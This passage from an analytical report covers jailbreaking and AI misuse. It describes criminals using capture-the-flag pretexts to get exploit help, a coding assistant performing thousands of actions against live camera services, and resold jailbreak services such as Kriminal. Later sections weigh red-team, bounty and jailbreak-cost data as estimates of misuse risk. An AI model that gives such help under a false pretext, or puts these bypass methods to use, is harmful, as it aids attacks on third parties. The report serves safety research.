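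Talos concludes that he was probably hoping to earn money from bounty reports, which is a normal motive for a bounty hunter. He may have asked for a backdoor only because he didn't know the rules. He could also have been a criminal using bounty hunting as an excuse. The full text of what he typed fits both explanations.

### Criminals who say they are playing

It is easier for a malicious user to pose as a player than to become one. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a hacker linked to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system he had already broken into. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. He then said he was competing in a capture-the-flag contest, and Gemini gave him information he could use to exploit the system.

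He seems to have learned from this, and began introducing many of his requests the same way. He used the pretext to ask for help with phishing, attacks on particular software and email services, and web shells, which are small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. According to Google, he kept this up for several weeks.

In Talos's logs, a Chinese-speaking user repeatedly described his work as a capture-the-flag contest, but his targets seemed to be live services. He wanted free use of AI models that other people were paying for, and access to surveillance cameras without an account. Over two long sessions, an AI coding assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions for him. It found recordings that anyone could open, some nearly 24 hours long, and built a player for them. He later tried to take over a server, but failed.

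Talos saw the same kind of claim succeed for many other users. The pretext works because a contestant who has to find a weakness in a system, write an exploit for it and bring back a hidden token needs nearly the same help as a criminal stealing a file. Google points out that the hacker's questions would have been harmless if a real contestant had asked them.

More than 90,000 people took part in picoCTF, a two-week contest, in 2019. If one in a hundred of them had asked a chatbot for help, that would have made about 900 honest requests, many of them from school students. Refusing everyone who mentions a contest would therefore mostly turn away people who were telling the truth.

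The pretext has limits. Nobody holds public contests in making nerve agents, so a chemist with bad intentions can't borrow it.

### Telling a real player from a false one

Some false claims to be a player should be easy to catch. Capture-the-flag players attack practice systems, but the assistant that found the camera recordings was connecting to commercial websites, so it could have questioned the user's story without judging the user's honesty. This check only works if the model itself connects to the target. When someone pastes code into a chat window, the model usually can't tell where it came from.

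The models in Talos's logs sometimes asked for a link to the bounty programme or a written agreement setting out what the user could test. A link proves that a programme exists, but not that the user is following its rules. A written agreement is easy to forge, especially with an AI to draft it. In one case the model instead agreed to confirm a flaw by reading data but refused to change or delete anything, whatever the bounty programme allowed. That limits the damage without requiring the model to judge who the user is, but it does little to stop a criminal who only wants to read someone's data.

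Identity checks, which Anthropic now requires for riskier security work, are harder to fool. They would have stopped the camera user if he had been unwilling to give his name, but they would have done less against the ShinyHunters affiliate, who could have shown real bounty payments from the companies he was extorting.

Google acted against the hacker's accounts and other resources, and strengthened Gemini and its classifiers to refuse help with such attacks. Google doesn't say how often the stricter version refuses real contestants, so readers can't tell whether the changes made Gemini better at distinguishing the two groups or just made it refuse more often.

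### How methods pass from players to criminals

Hughes and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, say that criminals rarely discover new kinds of software flaw or invent new attack methods. Most come from academics, security companies and governments, and criminals adapt them. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, the methods players discover today are a reasonable guide to what criminals will try later.

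Between 2010 and 2016, bug bounty hunters reported real security flaws to a Chinese platform called WooYun. Somebody has since condensed more than 85,000 of those reports into an add-on for Claude Code that prompts the model to examine software as an experienced researcher would. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that threat actors were experimenting with the add-on. Google doesn't report whether it helped them find any flaws.

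Jailbreaks spread in a less orderly way. Aliapoulios described to IT Brew a chain of platforms that runs from 4chan through Discord to Telegram. People can also enter it from X, where users promote new tools and link to the Discord groups. IT Brew adds that merely breaking an AI company's rules can be legal. Someone who posts a jailbreak on Discord for fun may therefore never know that it later helped a fraudster.

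Many jailbreak methods no longer work by the time criminals get them, and some never worked. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* covers a year of activity to July 2026 on forums, Telegram and the code-sharing site GitHub. She writes that the early jailbreaks people shared often didn't work, and that some from 2023 still circulate. More recently, users have been testing methods on several models and building software that retries automatically. Some players on Dreadnode's Crucible platform also wrote scripts.

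A good jailbreak method can quickly become a product. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, a Russian-speaking seller posted a jailbreak tutorial on a forum in March 2026 and was advertising a hacking tool based on it less than three months later.

Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports on thousands of posts from 16 underground forums between February and August 2026. Jailbreaking was still the largest topic, and discussion of it rose by about three quarters. Over the same period, skilled users were moving to open-weight models, and some were removing the models' safety training themselves. If that continues, the criminals who rely on players' jailbreaks will increasingly be the less skilled ones. However, post counts only measure discussion, and people may discuss jailbreaks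 more when jailbreaks are getting harder to find.

### Renting a jailbreak by the month

A criminal who can't jailbreak a model can pay for a service that does it for him. In August 2026 the security company ThreatDown analyzed one of these services, Kriminal, which has an ordinary public website. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that Kriminal is more or less a jailbreak wrapped around other companies' models, although it advertises itself as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". The site's code lists its suppliers. Most requests go to xAI's Grok, and some go to models from Mistral, Meta and Anthropic. Kriminal adds the same block of jailbreak instructions to every request.

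ThreatDown doesn't trace where those instructions came from. It also doesn't report testing how much harmful help customers get, or whether the instructions work on Claude as well as on Grok. Kriminal claims 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, an average of eight per user, which would not be enough to run much of a criminal operation.

Other sellers remove the safeguards differently or leave them in place. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports on a service using the name WormGPT in *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* ("Neural networks on sale on the dark web disguised as special hacking AI", 2026). Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes Luciferus, and The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a reseller of Anthropic's models.

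| Service | What the customer gets | Price | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kriminal | Grok and other companies' models, with a jailbreak added | $12.99 to $99 a month | 2,300 by its own count |
| WormGPT | Mistral-7B, a small open model | $20 to $50 a month is typical for such services | Over 4,000 accounts, about 200 paying |
| Luciferus | A model without safeguards, possibly Alibaba's open model Qwen | $35 to $75 a month in its forum advertisement | Unknown |
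| Poison Claude | Claude, through a pool of accounts | 5% to 15% of the official price | 881 |

Only Kriminal depends on a jailbreak. Luciferus customers don't need one, and its seller doesn't have to worry that an AI company will block the method. Poison Claude passes requests on to Anthropic, so customers presumably still have to get past Claude's safeguards. Its operator can also read everything they type.

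WormGPT's customers seem to be getting very little for their money. Researchers from the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined it and found that its promised self-modifying viruses did not exist. A malware analyst at another firm told Vedomosti that removing a model's restrictions doesn't make it cleverer. Oleg Skulkin, who runs a threat intelligence service at BI.ZONE, says the main buyers of such services are beginners who don't want to jailbreak a model or run one themselves.

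Kriminal's customers need no skill at jailbreaking, so the skill of contest players is better compared with that of suppliers. A supplier needs a method that works for most customers' requests and keeps working for months, which is close to what Anthropic pays its bounty hunters to find. Suppliers can also choose whichever model is easiest to break. Kriminal's reliance on Grok is consistent with FAR.AI's finding that universal jailbreaks cost far less to find for Grok than for the leading Claude and GPT models, although FAR.AI tested a newer version of Grok.

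One skilled person can therefore supply thousands of unskilled ones with jailbreaks, which is a good reason to take the best players' results seriously even if most criminals are bad at jailbreaking. This supply can also be fragile. xAI receives the same block of instructions with every request from Kriminal, which should be fairly easy to recognise, although ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because each of its suppliers sees only part of the operation.

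Subscriptions may matter less as free alternatives spread. ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026) counts 6,644 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, whose publishers say they have removed the safeguards. Users downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. Most of those downloads probably had nothing to do with crime, and ThreatDown didn't test whether the safeguards had been removed.

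Forum advertisements are a poor guide to how many criminals use these models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched 16,106 listings from three underground forums for the names of known uncensored models and found only 32 that mentioned one. About 20 of these promoted applications, and in the rest skilled users explained how to build one. Sellers have good reason not to name the model they use, as Kriminal's false advertising shows, so the true number is probably higher.

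### What a security contest can tell researchers

Researchers outside AI have also used contest players to represent other people. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) reports on online group discussions with 17 of the 25 members of the top five teams in picoCTF 2019, some of them minors. Carnegie Mellon University runs the contest, which had more than 90,000 participants that year and gave them two weeks to solve 124 security puzzles.

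Cuevas and colleagues call capture-the-flag teams "a naturally good proxy" for security engineering teams, especially scattered groups doing short jobs such as checking code for bugs. This claim is much narrower than saying that players resemble criminals, because it concerns short, legal work on ordinary software. They support it by noting that both kinds of team use the same skills, that employers use contests to screen applicants, and that bounty platforms use contests for training. They assume the resemblance in their research and did not test it by studying bounty teams for comparison, though they recommend a field study of bounty hunters working in teams.

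They also studied an unusual group, the top five teams. Of the 46,052 teams that registered, 18,201 solved at least one puzzle and only 13 solved them all. The top five can show how excellent teams work, but not what an average contestant can do.

Some of what they found has parallels in crime. The teams divided the puzzles by speciality, with one member handling cryptography and another websites. They recruited strangers based on past results, and the members of the second- and third-place teams had never worked together before. Hughes and colleagues describe similar specialisation among cybercriminals, with some groups breaking into systems and others renting out networks of hijacked computers. The players competed to learn, have fun, meet people, win prizes and measure themselves against others. Hughes and colleagues report that newcomers to cybercrime also value friendship and belonging,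 as much as technical knowledge. This is one reason they think people overrate jailbroken chatbots as a way to learn hacking.

Players may therefore resemble newcomers to cybercrime more than they resemble established criminals. This is plausible, but Cuevas and colleagues interviewed only players, and Hughes and colleagues studied only the underground. A more direct test would compare the same person's behavior in both roles. If the ShinyHunters affiliate's story is true, HackerOne has his bounty reports and Anthropic has records of his attacks, but neither company has published a comparison.

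## Turning red-team results into an estimate of misuse risk

Even if contest players matched criminals exactly in skill and patience, their success rate would be only one of the numbers needed to estimate risk. Several research groups have proposed ways to estimate the others, and trying a simple method first makes it easier to see why they need such elaborate ones.

### Why 3.4% does not become 97%

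In Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.9656ⁿ. Someone who made 10 attempts would then have about a 30% chance of breaking the model at least once, and someone who made 100 would have about a 97% chance.

Neither figure estimates a criminal's chance of success, partly because 3.4% is an average over 22 models. At the rates Gray Swan published for each model, at least one of ten tries would succeed about 14% of the time against the most resistant model and 49% against the least resistant.

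Differences between people matter more. The top ten players had nearly 900 successes each, while the others averaged about 27, if Gray Swan counted both in the same way. This affects the formula, as an extreme example shows. Suppose one attacker in ten succeeds on 34% of attempts and the other nine never succeed. The overall rate is still 3.4%, but only about 10% of the attackers have succeeded after ten tries, and the figure is the same after 100 because the rest lack the skill.

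Shared methods, by contrast, raise a malicious user's chance of success. After the contest, the organisers ran 4,700 of the strongest attacks against 19 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that a single attempt elicited 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and that ten attempts elicited nearly all of them on most models. A criminal with a good attack can therefore do much better than 30% in ten tries, while one who has to invent an attack may do much worse.

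Real attackers also face bans, which players don't. If one failed attempt in ten led to a ban, an attacker with only one account would have about a 26% chance of succeeding before losing it, however many times he was willing to try. If he could buy replacement accounts cheaply, his chance of success would return to near 97% after 100 tries.

Players also had different goals. Those who typed directly to an agent got it to take a forbidden action in 4.2% of user sessions, and those who hid instructions in data did so in 36.8%. Someone who asks a chatbot for malware is closer to a third group, who typed requests for prohibited content and succeeded in 4.8% of sessions. But that category also included copyrighted text, which few criminals need a jailbreak to obtain.

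*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate for a particular *threat model*, which specifies what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue, and what conditions they work under. Changing any of these changes what the rate estimates. The paper likens careless use of success rates to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. The 3.4% is a good estimate for volunteers pursuing those 44 goals in the spring of 2025. More data from the same contest would make it more precise but would not make it apply to fraudsters.

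### Adding up the kinds of user

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the risk from hacking into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. For contest results it helps to divide the third factor in two, because getting an answer out of a model and making use of it are separate achievements. It also helps to do the calculation separately for each kind of user and then add up the results:

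Risk = the sum, over all kinds of user, of *N* × *A* × *P* × *U* × *H*

| Term | Meaning | What contests and bounties can add |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | How many people of this kind would misuse the model | Nothing, since the organisers invite the players |
| *A* | How many harmful projects each of them starts in a year | Nothing |
| *P* | The chance of getting past the safeguards | A good deal, if the players' skill, time and goals are close to this group's |
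| *U* | The extra chance that a project succeeds because of the model's help | Something, if the organisers compare the answers with those of an unguarded model |
| *H* | The harm if it succeeds | Nothing |

Some invented numbers show why the separate rows matter:

| Kind of user | *N* | *A* | *P* | *U* | *H* | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner fraudsters | 10,000 | 20 | 50% | 1% | $2,000 | $2 million |
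| Skilled extortionists | 50 | 10 | 90% | 2% | $1 million | $9 million |
| People seeking a mass-casualty weapon | 5 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% | $100 billion | $5 million |

Suppose the company blocks the tricks that beginners use, and beginners' chance of success falls from 50% to 5%. Because beginners make nearly all the attempts, the overall success rate falls by about the same amount. The expected harm falls only from $16 million to $14.2 million, but a contest full of beginners would make this look like a tenfold improvement.

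Murray and colleagues tried to quantify their four factors for nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of these, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They disagreed far more about how much AI would change the quantities (the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage) than about the probabilities. Some of this is inevitable, because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. So crowd data mostly help estimate the probabilities, which experts already disagree about least.

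For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which they published so that other experts could point to the ones they disputed.

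Anyone using the sum also has to decide which users count as the same kind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that AI developers often leave this vague. The paper proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would write this description before testing, much as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before running a trial. For Gray Swan's challenge, the description would list the time as one month and the organisation as a single person. It would leave knowledge of the subject blank, because nobody has published the players' backgrounds.

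### From a red team's hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives the most detailed method for estimating *P*. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer argues that an AI assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from misuse above some threshold. It covers only *novices*, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

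Clymer and colleagues measure the novice's difficulty by time instead of success rate. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) makes a similar proposal for AI agents, because a success rate doesn't reflect the effort an attack takes. It measures how long a red teamer takes to achieve the first jailbreak, using the statistics that medical researchers use for survival times.

The safety case method has five steps:

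1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red teamers try to get answers to them, in any order and by any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer of a model without safeguards). The developer plots a curve for each person, showing how many requests they have fulfilled after a given time.
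3. The developer adds time for bans. Nobody loses an account during the main test, but the developer tells red teamers when the system would have banned them and adds the cost to their time. A second team finds out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try.
4. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the requests and hours in the test.
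5. An *uplift model* converts the extra time into expected harm.

The last step depends on the assumption that safeguards slow a novice down without changing what he eventually learns. Suppose he needs answers to *r* requests and can use *Q* a day. With an unguarded model he finishes in *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards he also spends *E*(*r*) days getting around them, where *E* comes from the red team's curves, so he reaches the same chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days. The developer then estimates how many novices would keep going that long.

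In a simplified example, again with invented numbers, 100 novices a year start a project that needs 90 answers, and each can use three answers a day. Anyone who gets all 90 has a 5% chance of causing the harm.

| | Days needed | Novices who would keep going that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 180 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40 | 2.0 |
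| Assistant with safeguards that take 60 days to evade | 90 | 10 | 0.5 |

The uplift is the difference from the first row. The assistant adds 1.8 successes a year without safeguards and 0.3 with them.

Only the 60 days come from the red team. The result is at least as sensitive to the number of novices who would persist for 90 days. No contest or bounty measures that number, so the developer would have to rely on experts' judgment. If 30 people would persist instead of 10, the safeguarded assistant would add 1.3 successes a year instead of 0.3, with the same red-team data. Records of real misuse could narrow down that number a little. The Tumbler Ridge attacker kept returning to ChatGPT for eight months, but she spent little of that time getting past refusals.

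Clymer and colleagues expect the red team to keep working after the model's release, because many more people will then be looking for weaknesses. Its members should be able to search the internet for other people's jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a malicious user could. If the estimated risk is on course to pass the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is enough, the researchers simulated a universal jailbreak appearing without warning. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because each novice still had months of work to do.

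### Correcting for the red team's advantages

Red teamers have a stock of harmful requests ready, so one who finds a universal jailbreak can run through all of them in an afternoon. A novice with the same jailbreak would benefit from only a few answers that day, because he would then have to act on them.

In the researchers' example, the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours using any jailbreaks it has detected, so the novice's method may have stopped working by the time he asks his next question. The red teamer has already finished by then. Without a correction, the test would overstate both how useful jailbreaks are and the risk.

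Their solution is to update the safeguards during the test every 24 hours, or sooner if a red teamer has fulfilled a set number of requests. That number is the most a novice could use in a day, which is three in their example. A red teamer who wants a fourth answer then has to beat the updated safeguards, as a novice would the next day.

A second difficulty is that red teamers find so few jailbreaks in a strong system that the developer learns little about how well the updates work. The developer can then make several variations of each jailbreak and give them to different red teamers, as though each person had found one. This gives the developer more cases to learn from.

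The researchers deliberately leave some of the red team's other advantages in place because doing so makes the estimate more cautious. Red teamers can start with the easiest requests, while a novice has to ask about whatever his project needs next. They also learn whether each answer is good enough. A novice who acts on a wrong answer may lose weeks. A test could imitate that loss by penalising wrong submissions heavily, but only if the red teamers don't already know the answers, which becomes hard to guarantee when the same people test successive versions.

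These corrections adjust for differences in circumstances, but they still assume that the red team is better than the novices at getting past safeguards. Clymer and colleagues support this assumption by proposing to hire people for that skill and pay them well for success. The assumption seems safe for most novices but would be much less safe for trained scientists. Their model leaves out trained scientists, although working scientists account for all five of the biological cases Anthropic described in September 2026.

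The uplift model also treats each misuse attempt as independent, but one seller can supply the same jailbreak to thousands of customers. The model does not cover harms that need only one or two answers, and Clymer and colleagues say their method is hard to apply to them. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is usually better than none.

### The cost of breaking four models

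FAR.AI measures the difficulty of finding one universal jailbreak by its cost, such as $58 for Grok 4.5, instead of the time it takes. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain how they arrived at these figures in *AI Security Leaderboard*.

The researchers adapted most of their 67 jailbreak building blocks from research papers, code repositories and online communities. Software combined these at random, and one experienced red teamer chose further combinations by hand. They tried every attack on a few forbidden requests in each of five subjects and dropped the ones that failed on more than half. An attack counted as universal if it eventually worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a subject.

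The $58 is an average, calculated by dividing the money spent testing random attacks against Grok by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and doesn't know in advance which attack will work. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries each attack on eight requests and then runs the promising ones on about 100 to confirm that they work. This estimate multiplies the price of a request by the number of requests the attacker would need, and accounts for many successful attacks being near-copies of one another.

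| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

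The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including the two weak ones. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), doesn't make this clear. It describes $58 as enough for an attack on Grok that drew out harmful information in every subject tested.

The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit for cases in which the researchers found no universal jailbreak. They are 95% confident that if one exists among attacks of this kind, finding it would cost at least that much. The figure depends on how many attacks they tried, so it can't show whether Claude is harder to break than GPT. It is less than half of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow their novice. The amounts for Grok and Gemini would deter almost no one.

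All the prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they cover only the use of the model. They leave out the attacker's time and the cost of replacing banned accounts, an omission that could be important. About one random attack in 16 was universal against Grok in at least one subject, so someone using this method would typically send more than 200 plainly forbidden requests before being sure of a jailbreak. A company that monitors its accounts would have a good chance of noticing them.

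Other choices make the models look stronger than they are. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which tend to do better against the strongest models but cost more to run. Their automated grader also missed about 24% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers recognised.

The red teamer's attacks worked far more often than the random ones, but both sets tended to work best on the same models and subjects. Across the ten combinations of the two weak models and five subjects, the two sets' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks more effective against weak points that random search had already exposed. If that holds more widely, a crowd of ordinary players could show where a model is weak but would understate how easily an expert could exploit it. The evidence is thin because it comes from one expert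 and from attacks that all used the same building blocks.

In the risk sum, the price differences mean that *P* depends on the easiest model to jailbreak that is good enough for the job, since people can switch models after a refusal. An improvement in one company's contest results may therefore do little to reduce the total risk. It helps most where the weaker models can't do the work.

### Whether a jailbroken model still gives good answers

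Timm and colleagues graded answers for detail and relevance but did not check whether they were correct. An attacker might therefore pay $58 for instructions that don't work. Earlier research found that some complicated jailbreaks make a model less capable, a loss researchers call the *jailbreak tax*. In one study, the loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the jailbreak.

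Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much accuracy five of Anthropic's models lost under 28 jailbreaks. Fifteen of the jailbreaks came from submissions to the company's bug bounty, five from expert red teamers at the UK and US government institutes, and eight from published work. They applied each jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science tests, most of them about biology, and compared the model's accuracy with and without it. They also tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak.

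Jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, by an average of 33.1%. They reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, by 7.7% when it could reason at length. The jailbroken Opus still did better on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. A malicious user may therefore gain more from jailbreaking a strong model than from using a weaker one that never refuses.

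One jailbreak, found by an automated search for text that misleads the classifiers, lowered Opus's performance by only about 2%. It also got past Anthropic's current classifiers on 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests. Most of the other 27 jailbreaks no longer get past these classifiers. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less useful when arguing that the model is safe.

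That is sensible advice, but the study doesn't show that the answers players obtain are useful. Its jailbreaks kept the original question, though they often disguised it, whereas Anthropic's bounty hunters often made the question vaguer. A capable model can answer a vague question very well and still tell someone seeking a weapon little.

The researchers also knew the right answers, so they could pick the way of asking that worked best. An attacker couldn't do that and would probably lose somewhat more accuracy. Correct answers to biology questions also don't directly measure *U*, the extra chance that a real project succeeds. Measuring that would require watching people try to carry out the work with and without the model.

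The loss also depended on the task, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that mostly needed recall. In a preliminary trial on a longer task that the model carried out as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%, even with a version of Opus 4.6 that had no training to refuse.

This probably offers little reassurance about the banned account holders in Anthropic's study, most of whom used a coding agent. The largest performance losses came from jailbreaks that put the request into a complicated code, which the model had to decipher as it worked. Jailbreaks that relied on role-play or inserted instructions reduced performance by less than 10% for every model above Haiku. Most criminals seem to use false stories, which are simpler still and leave the request in plain language, so they probably reduce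 performance by almost nothing.
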